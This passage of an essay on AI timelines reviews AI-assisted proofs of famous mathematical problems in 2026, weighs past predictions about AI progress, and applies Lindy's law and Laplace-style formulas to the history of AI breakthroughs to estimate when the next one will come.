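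The first famous problem was settled in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant.

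People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test its models, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no training specifically for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. Nine outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. The model had not given a value for δ, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, showed that δ could be 0.014.

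The proof used number systems that specialists already knew well, but on a problem where these systems were not expected to help. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, suggested a way to measure how much invention a proof needs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, include the proposal. Imagine giving an expert a coded hint of k bits, after which the expert needs time t to reconstruct the proof. The difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of

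2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possible hints. A 10-bit hint therefore adds about a thousand to the difficulty and a 20-bit hint about a million. Gowers thought a fairly short hint would have been enough here: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. He was relieved that the model had not proved the conjecture instead, since that would probably have taken a major new idea.

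Even so, Gowers predicted that AI mathematics was not about to plateau. He expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked, and it did so within six months.

The next result, in July, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed everywhere. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

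Anyone can check the counterexample in a few minutes, but finding it is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force would be very unlikely to find it. People later worked out a geometric reason for the cancellation. A cubic polynomial with three different factors can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

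In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a smooth three-dimensional flow of fluid can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

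But people had already come close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In Gowers's terms, even the rumour was a useful hint, because it suggested a solution was within reach. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to fall next. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger solution.

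The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, implies that on most random inputs quantum computers cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In August 2026 four Stanford researchers proved this for the special case in which the quantum computer looks at its data in a fixed number of rounds. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the general conjecture with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and had a full proof on its third day. The models wrote the theorems, the Lean version and the first draft of the paper, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). The company's David Turturean built the system and revised the paper.

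Two weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the proof within a day.

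Alpöge supplied the direction, according to a letter Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The letter describes a plan to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new, and says that Alpöge found the right setting for the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, with tens of steps that left him in awe. One was to repeat a certain construction √X times when working with a sum of length X.

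Mathematicians don't yet know how much of the full proof is new. In October OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the earlier proof combined many things people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say whether the full proof built a deep new theory or mostly used existing techniques.

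The claim that language models have no new ideas is therefore false if it means that they can only repeat or slightly vary solutions they have read. It is still unclear whether they can build new theories, as mathematicians do when a field's existing concepts are no longer enough. The unit distance proof doesn't show that they can, and nobody understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it does.

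The timing surprised forecasters too. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. Thirty-five days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" for a proof, and a week before, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within the next 40 days was 0.05%. Matt Schwartz, however, had bet $200 at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026.

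### Marcus's predictions of 2022 and 2025

Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that more scaling would not bring real understanding. The essay failed as a prediction of a stall, but that December Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and present invented facts fluently.

Marcus also made a checkable prediction about AGI in May 2022, when he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered Elon Musk a bet that it would not manage three of them. The five were following a film, reliably answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

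The bet has three years to run, but AI has come close on the last item. GPT-6 Astra translated the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day. The item on code remains open because it requires AI to write "bug-free" code "reliably". Agents now write far longer programs, but they are poor at finding their own mistakes.

By October 2025 Marcus was more confident. *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) argues that language models are not the route to AGI and still cannot handle situations unlike their training data. The essay also cites Andrej Karpathy's view that useful agents were not close and AGI was a decade away. The prediction that AGI was not imminent has held for 14 months under the strict definition. The claim about unfamiliar situations was too strong, for the same reasons as Ruthenis's claim. Agents also improved much faster than the essay suggested.

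In the same essay, Marcus mocks an exaggerated claim by Bubeck about AI and mathematics. OpenAI staff had announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that people had already published. Marcus was right about that episode, but it was a poor basis for predicting later progress. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

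### The optimists' record

The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In March 2027 of the scenario, a company develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. That date is still three months away, but it looks too early, since OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

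The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% at that time. The forecasters reviewed their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Most people took both predictions to be about software worldwide, and in that sense both failed.

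An earlier forecast by Amodei has done better. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and that it would be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and create difficult codebases from scratch. Models can now prove unsolved theorems. The forecast as a whole is hard to prove wrong, because he added that powerful AI could take much longer.

Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years, probably by the end of 2025. That prediction was wrong by any demanding definition of "smarter". OpenAI met Sam Altman's goal of an AI research intern by September 2026, but only by its own definition, which allows human direction. His target date for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

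Optimists have often been wrong about dates, usually because they expected things too early. Their errors have mostly been smaller than those of people who expected a stall, though company heads also worded their predictions more vaguely and had investors to persuade.

### What the record can show

Reinforcement learning worked much better than Ruthenis expected, and that one mistake accounts for most of the failed predictions in the table. Counting them as separate failures would make Ruthenis's record look worse than it is.

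A failed prediction also counts only against the kind of stall it predicted. Suppose that in early 2025 someone thought three possibilities equally likely: language models were already stalling, they would stall later but before AGI, or they would not stall. Suppose also that a year like 2026 had a 2% chance of happening if they were already stalling, and a 40% chance otherwise. After such a year, the chance that they had already been stalling falls from 33% to about 2%, while the chance of each other possibility rises to about 49%. The total chance of a stall before AGI falls from 67% to 51%. These numbers are invented, but whenever a year like 2026 is equally likely with a later stall or no stall, it gives no evidence about which of the two is true.

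Some of the progress may also have depended on new techniques. Someone who said in 2022 that text prediction alone would stall could argue that reasoning training prevented the stall. Ruthenis can't make the same defence, because Ruthenis's prediction included such training. But in September OpenAI mentioned a "step change" in its internal model's performance. If a new method caused it, the Navier–Stokes proof would be partly evidence that breakthroughs arrive quickly, and weaker evidence that existing methods are enough.

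Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. The Riemann hypothesis takes a sentence or two to state, and once it is written in Lean, a computer can certify a proof that no person has read. Most work has no such check, and even a program's specification leaves out much of what its users want. Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If a model drafted 10,000 wedding plans, it would have to ask the couple which one was good.

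## How often has AI had a breakthrough since the 1990s?

Step 4 of the argument requires an estimate of how often breakthroughs occur. AI has had between three and nine since 1990, depending on how large an advance must be to qualify. Six is a reasonable middle figure, though the six differ greatly in size and in how suddenly they arrived.

### Six breakthroughs

In the 1980s the leading AI products were expert systems, which applied rules that people had written by hand. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) explains that getting these rules from experts could take years or even decades, and that the systems became brittle as they grew. In the 1990s statistical learning took over, and programs found the rules in data instead. To predict pneumonia, a hospital could collect the records of patients with and without it, and a program would look for the pattern that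 gave the fewest errors. Some of the main methods, such as decision trees, dated from the mid-1980s, so they took about ten years to have a wide effect.

Statistical learning still relied on people to describe each case in terms the program could process. Somebody had to turn an MRI scan into features such as "inflammation" before the program could use it. Deep learning removed most of this work. A deep network learns its own features from the raw image. Its early layers respond to lines and colours, and later layers combine these into windows or street signs.

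Researchers had known a practical way to train networks with several layers since 1986, but deep ones were slow and hard to train. Interest revived in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to deep networks. AlexNet came six years after Hinton's paper, but it used the training method from 1986, which was by then 26 years old.

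Long texts remained difficult for deep networks. The standard design, the LSTM (long short-term memory, from 1997), read one word at a time and kept a running summary of fixed size, so it tended to lose details. Training was also slow, because each step needed the result of the one before.

The transformer solved both problems with a mechanism called attention, which was already three years old. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to let a translation system look back at every word of the original sentence. The network gives each word j a score s_j for how relevant it is at the moment, and turns the scores into weights:

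w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i).

It then mixes information from the words in those proportions. Dhar gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was tired", where "it" means the chicken. If the network scores "chicken" at 2 and "road" and "cross" at 0, and ignores the other words, "chicken" gets 79% of the weight. If the last word were "wet", "road" should get most of the weight.

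Bahdanau's system still read the sentence one word at a time. Over the next two years, other researchers applied attention between the words of a single text. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the word-by-word reading and called the result the transformer. It could process all the words of a text at once during training, which suited GPUs well. By October 2019 Google was using a transformer called BERT in its search engine, five years after Bahdanau's paper and three years before ChatGPT.

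Until about 2020, a language system usually needed labelled examples for each task. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, learned to predict text and was then trained separately for each task. GPT-3, in 2020, had about 1,500 times as many parameters and could do many tasks after being given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Dhar considers large pre-trained models a new paradigm because they turned AI from a set of separate applications into a general-purpose technology. Yet GPT-3 required little invention, since its design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Language models began to have a wide effect with ChatGPT in 2022, four years after the first GPT.

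GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, and training on human preferences largely fixed this. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had used the method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger at 175 billion.

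The latest of the six is reasoning. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, but the models often made an early mistake and never corrected it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trained them to find and correct many of their mistakes. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than either on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

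Most of these ideas took between three and ten years to go from an early working version to wide use. The figures are rough because every idea builds on earlier ones, and the choice of starting point is subjective. The transformer and training on human preferences were both in print by the end of 2017, when few people could have said how much either would matter. The next breakthrough may also have been published already.

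### Three, six or nine

Other lists are shorter or longer because they serve different purposes. Dhar classifies systems by where they get their knowledge, and so counts three shifts: statistical learning, deep learning and large pre-trained models. On this view, the transformer is only a component of the third shift, and training on human preferences only refines a model's answers. Astral Codex Ten traces what led to today's language models and lists four landmarks since 1990, dated 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. It leaves out statistical learning and treats the transformer and the language model as one step.

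A list of AI breakthroughs posted in an online argument about AI timelines has seven entries since 2015. It includes skip connections, which make very deep networks trainable by letting information bypass some layers, and mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Breakthroughs since 1990 | Number |
|---|---|---|
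| A new source of knowledge for AI systems | Statistical learning, deep learning, large-scale pre-training | 3 |
| A major step towards today's language models | Deep learning, the transformer, human preferences, reasoning | 4 |
| Either of these | All six above | 6 |
| Also, an important component or technique | The six, plus skip connections, prompting for intermediate steps, mixture of experts | 9 |

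Over 36 years, the average interval is 12 years with the strictest threshold and four with the loosest.

All these lists are histories of language models, so they leave out advances that led elsewhere. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and diffusion models made today's image generators possible. People who think general intelligence will come from outside language modelling, such as Yann LeCun, have good reason to include some of these, which would raise the estimated rate of breakthroughs.

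### How large a jump was the transformer?

The transformer is on almost every list of AI breakthroughs, but its history makes it look more like the last of several steps than a sudden advance. Measurements of its effect also suggest that much of the benefit came later.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each improvement saved. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as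 efficient as the LSTM, because some of the savings overlapped.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted each with the usual kind of curve relating loss L to computation C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect model. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, which means that transformers gain more from each increase in computation. If an LSTM needs R times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same loss, setting the two curves equal shows that R grows in proportion to

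C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

Every tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9 at an easy target within the range of the experiments and 29 at a harder one. On the fitted curves, it was about 77 for the amounts of computation used in 2017.

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360, of which the switch from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer accounts for a factor of 352. (The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.) Another factor of 3.7 came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. They had been following advice from 2020 that led them to build models that were too large and train them on too little text. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Because these factors multiply,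 each one's share is calculated using logarithms, and the transformer's is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the estimate for 2023 assumes roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the largest LSTM runs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers also have much less practice at training large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

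Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, but largely accepts that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. This matters because its author, Anson Ho, also led the study that produced the figure of 22,000. The experiments show the advantage growing, but the factor of 352 is little more than an informed guess.

Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, this one invention can look like either a jump or steady algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer, and developers had kept increasing computation by a factor of 4.1 a year, as they did for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer's efficiency would then seem to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with another transformer.

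Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from this that if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, somebody would probably have noticed the idea soon afterwards, since by 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. However, a small test may not reveal such an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than alternatives at small scale but better at large scale, in which case researchers with little computation might reject a technique that the field needs.

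The measured gains don't match the lists very well either. Chinchilla, with a gain of a factor of 3.7, is on none of them, while mixture of experts is on the longest one with an estimated factor of only 2. That estimate may be too low, since Forethought cites later studies that found gains of 7 and 20. But the mismatch suggests that people remember a new kind of component more readily than a corrected mistake.

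### Steady improvement since 2018

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sees the history since 2017 as one very important change followed by modest ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes better data, new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, and methods for handling long texts, all of which Byrnes considers important.

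Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that used the hardware better, and 8 from better data:

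6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600.

This shows that the estimate is possible, but not that it is right, since other factors could also multiply to 600. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author of the paper replied that their study covered innovations only up to the first half of 2023.

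Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were bringing a fourfold gain each year. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, though he said it had probably been lower in the past. Byrnes suspects that some of the gain is counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its use of them falls from 60% of their capacity to 40% because a larger number is harder to connect. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but it also makes the extra chips as productive as the old ones. Anyone who counts the chips at full value and also includes the 1.5-fold improvement has counted the same gain twice.

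Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12 times the computation, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved them as much as using 3.7 times the computation. Both changes together were equivalent to increasing computation by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the two gains were independent, the total would be 44-fold (12 × 3.7), so here too the separate gains overlap.

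This is good evidence that progress is mostly incremental. No list of breakthroughs includes better data, which came from years of unglamorous work on collecting and filtering web pages. Better data probably also drove some of the progress at the frontier. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. New algorithms could hardly account for gains as large as some estimates imply, so much of the improvement must have come from better data.

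But the experiment used small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text. Large models can learn from almost any useful text, and filtering it too strictly may leave them short of data. Comparing small models also cannot measure the benefit of the many changes that made large training runs possible by keeping training stable or preventing it from running out of memory.

Both sides of this dispute may be right. A breakthrough can open up a direction that small improvements then exploit, and most of the measured gain may come from the small improvements. Their combined effect matters most for a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pre-training computation about tenfold. Six years of ordinary work on data and models brought a larger gain, though the comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different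 tests. This somewhat supports the objection to step 3, that many small improvements might take the place of a breakthrough.

### Naming breakthroughs afterwards

People usually call a technique a breakthrough after it has succeeded. In 2017, the year of the transformer, Hinton and two colleagues published a promising design called capsule networks, which was meant to overcome basic weaknesses in how networks recognise objects. Hardly anyone uses it now, so lists of breakthroughs leave it out. Even Hinton's layer-by-layer training of 2006, often cited as the start of deep learning, soon fell out of use, and AlexNet didn't use it. Counting only the successes gives a fair idea of how often breakthroughs have arrived, but it is little help in estimating the chance that any particular candidate will become one.

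Recent breakthroughs are especially hard to judge. In December 2024, three months after o1-preview came out, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, described a sudden change of mood in the industry. News reports said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models, and observers were unsure whether progress was slowing. The three authors thought letting models reason for longer could bring rapid gains, but that these would be unpredictable and uneven.

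Progress now appears to have been speeding up at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from treating reasoning models and other models as separate groups. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

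OpenAI's models give a cleaner comparison because, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129 on Epoch AI's index, and o1-preview scored 136 a month later. Models without reasoning training were gaining about 6 points a year, so this 7-point gain was more than a year's progress. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time must therefore have come from later training and reasoning.

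Even so, it is unclear how much of the acceleration came from reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. On METR's time horizons, it came in October. The April date may be imprecise, but developers were also changing other things that year, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how much computation a model could spend on an answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, scored higher than o1-preview on the index in February 2025, though by then OpenAI's newer reasoning models scored higher still.

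The size of a jump also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra capability, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. If a model's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 and then to 4, the second improvement is twice as large in hours but the same size as a ratio. Both descriptions are correct, so which improvements belong on a list of "large jumps" can depend on which one is used.

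The last of the six breakthroughs was in 2024, but that is weak evidence that nothing as important has happened since. OpenAI's figures show a large improvement in pre-training between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, but not whether it came from more computation, better data or a new method. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so if one of them made a breakthrough in 2026, outsiders might not learn of it for years.

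## How can the dates of past breakthroughs be turned into a forecast?

The simplest method uses only the date of the last breakthrough. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. He dated the transformer to 2017 and deep learning to 2010, so he estimated a wait of nine more years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. He also gave a 25% chance that the wait would be at most three years for an advance like the transformer, and a 25% chance that it would be at most five for one like deep learning.

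### Where Alexander's numbers come from

Suppose that a years have passed since the last breakthrough, and that today is a random moment in the wait for the next one. The share of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the next breakthrough is more than t years away, that share is less than a/(a + t). A random number between 0 and 1 falls below a/(a + t) with exactly that probability, so

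P(no breakthrough in the next t years) = a / (a + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so a = 9. The chance of no successor within three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, so the chance that one arrives is 25%, which is Alexander's figure. The chance of no successor within nine years is 9/(9 + 9), or 50%.

| Chance that a successor has arrived | Wait after the transformer (a = 9) | Wait after deep learning (a = 16) |
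|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

The range is enormous. Very long waits are likely enough that the average wait is infinite, although the median is only nine years.

However, Lindy's law is often stated in terms of the average, which changes the forecast. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average remaining lifetime equals age, the chance of no successor is the square of the formula above, (a/(a + t))². The median wait for a successor to the transformer falls from nine years to 3.7, and the 25% point from three years to 1.4. Both versions are reasonable readings of "about as long again".

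### What Lindy's law assumes

In Alexander's version, the yearly chance of a successor is 1/9, or 11%, when the transformer is nine years old, and half that when it is eighteen. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) explains why such a decline might be realistic. Most innovations that fail do so early, so a widely adopted one has already survived the period when failure is most likely.

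This better describes how long people will keep using the transformer than when the next breakthrough will come, because a new technique doesn't have to replace the old one. Reasoning arrived in 2024 and people kept using the transformer, so it could last for decades while several equally important techniques are added to it.

The formula can also be justified without assuming that old technologies become harder to replace. Perhaps breakthroughs arrive at a constant but unknown rate. Each year without one is then evidence that the rate is low, so the forecaster's estimate of it falls even though the rate stays the same.

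The assumption that today is a random moment is also doubtful. Someone who used the formula in 2018, a year after the transformer, would have given an 89% chance of an equally important advance by 2026. Someone who used it in 2020 would have given a 67% chance of one by the same date. Whether these forecasts failed depends on whether reasoning was as important as the transformer, which is still a matter of opinion.

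A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that people interested in the arrival of AI are not spread evenly over time. If their number keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. With a doubling every two years, a random member of this group should expect a median wait of two years, however long ago the transformer was invented. I would give this argument little weight, because the answer depends on who belongs to the group, and nobody has a good way to decide that.

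In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a reader makes the simpler objection that the chance of success should rise over time because technology improves. Alexander partly agrees. He thinks ideas get harder to find but fields also gain researchers, and that these effects usually cancel out. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Even if he is right about the effect of more researchers, the bound applies to the next advance of a given size, not to the one that supplies a particular missing ability.

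### Counting all the breakthroughs

Lindy's law uses only the time since the last breakthrough. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives a formula that uses the whole history. Let λ be the average number of breakthroughs per year, and assume it is constant but unknown. If λ were known, the chance of no breakthrough in t years would be e^(−λt).

Before looking at any data, Sevilla and Erdil weight each possible rate in proportion to 1/λ. This treats a rate between one a year and one a decade as just as likely as a rate between one a decade and one a century. The choice is neutral in the sense that it gives the same forecast whether one measures time in months or years. After n breakthroughs in T years, the weight on each rate becomes proportional to λ^(n−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives

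P(no breakthrough in the next t years) = (T / (T + t))^n.

With n = 1 and T = 9, this is Alexander's formula for the transformer, so Lindy's law is the same method applied to a history that begins with the latest breakthrough.

AI has had between three and nine breakthroughs in the 36 years since 1990, depending on what counts as one. The table shows what each count implies for the next ten years. (Eight is the longest list without mixture of experts.)

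| Breakthroughs since 1990 | Chance of at least one more in ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 9.4 years |
| 4 | 62% | 6.8 years |
| 6 | 77% | 4.4 years |
| 8 | 86% | 3.3 years |
| 9 | 89% | 2.9 years |

For three breakthroughs, for example, the chance of none is (36/46)³, or 48%.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one to n when the forecaster fixed the period in advance, but advise against it when the forecaster chose the period to begin with a breakthrough. The period here is closer to the second case because it begins with the rise of statistical learning, so the table uses n alone. Adding one would raise the first figure from 52% to 62%.

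How people define a breakthrough matters much more than that adjustment. Sevilla and Erdil also estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. They got 52% from the date of the last one, 62% from the last three and 56% from the last fourteen. Seismologists agree on what a magnitude 8 earthquake is, so using more history changed the estimate only a little. The same history of AI gives estimates from 52% to 89%, because people disagree about which events to count.

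A looser definition of a breakthrough makes the next one look closer, but a smaller advance may not supply what is missing. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, puts reasoning in the same class as the transformer. It estimates that such advances come every few years, and counts one in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. Even in its fastest scenario, AGI needs several more and so arrives no earlier than the end of 2028 without unusual luck. The essay adds that several might still be too few unless they addressed specific weaknesses, such as continual learning and tasks with no clear right answer.

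### Enough breakthroughs, and the right ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, guessed in a 2023 TED talk that it was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, so AGI might need fewer. One of those breakthroughs may have happened since, if reasoning models were a large enough advance to count.

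Yudkowsky didn't say how likely each number was. Suppose, as an example, that zero, one and two are equally likely from today, and that transformer-sized advances have arrived three times in 36 years. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 52%. The same assumptions give the chance of exactly one as

n × (T / (T + t))^n × t / (T + t),

which is 3 × 0.479 × 0.217, or 31%. Since the chance of none is 48%, the chance of two or more is 21%.

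These breakthroughs might still be the wrong ones. An advance as large as the transformer could make models much cheaper to train without helping them learn from experience. If each has a chance q of supplying something that is missing, useful breakthroughs arrive at only q times the general rate, and the formula becomes

P(no useful breakthrough in the next t years) = (T / (T + qt))^n.

The last column below uses q = ½.

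| Breakthroughs still needed | Chance of having them in ten years, if all are useful | If half are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 52% | 32% |
| 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Each number equally likely | 58% | 47% |

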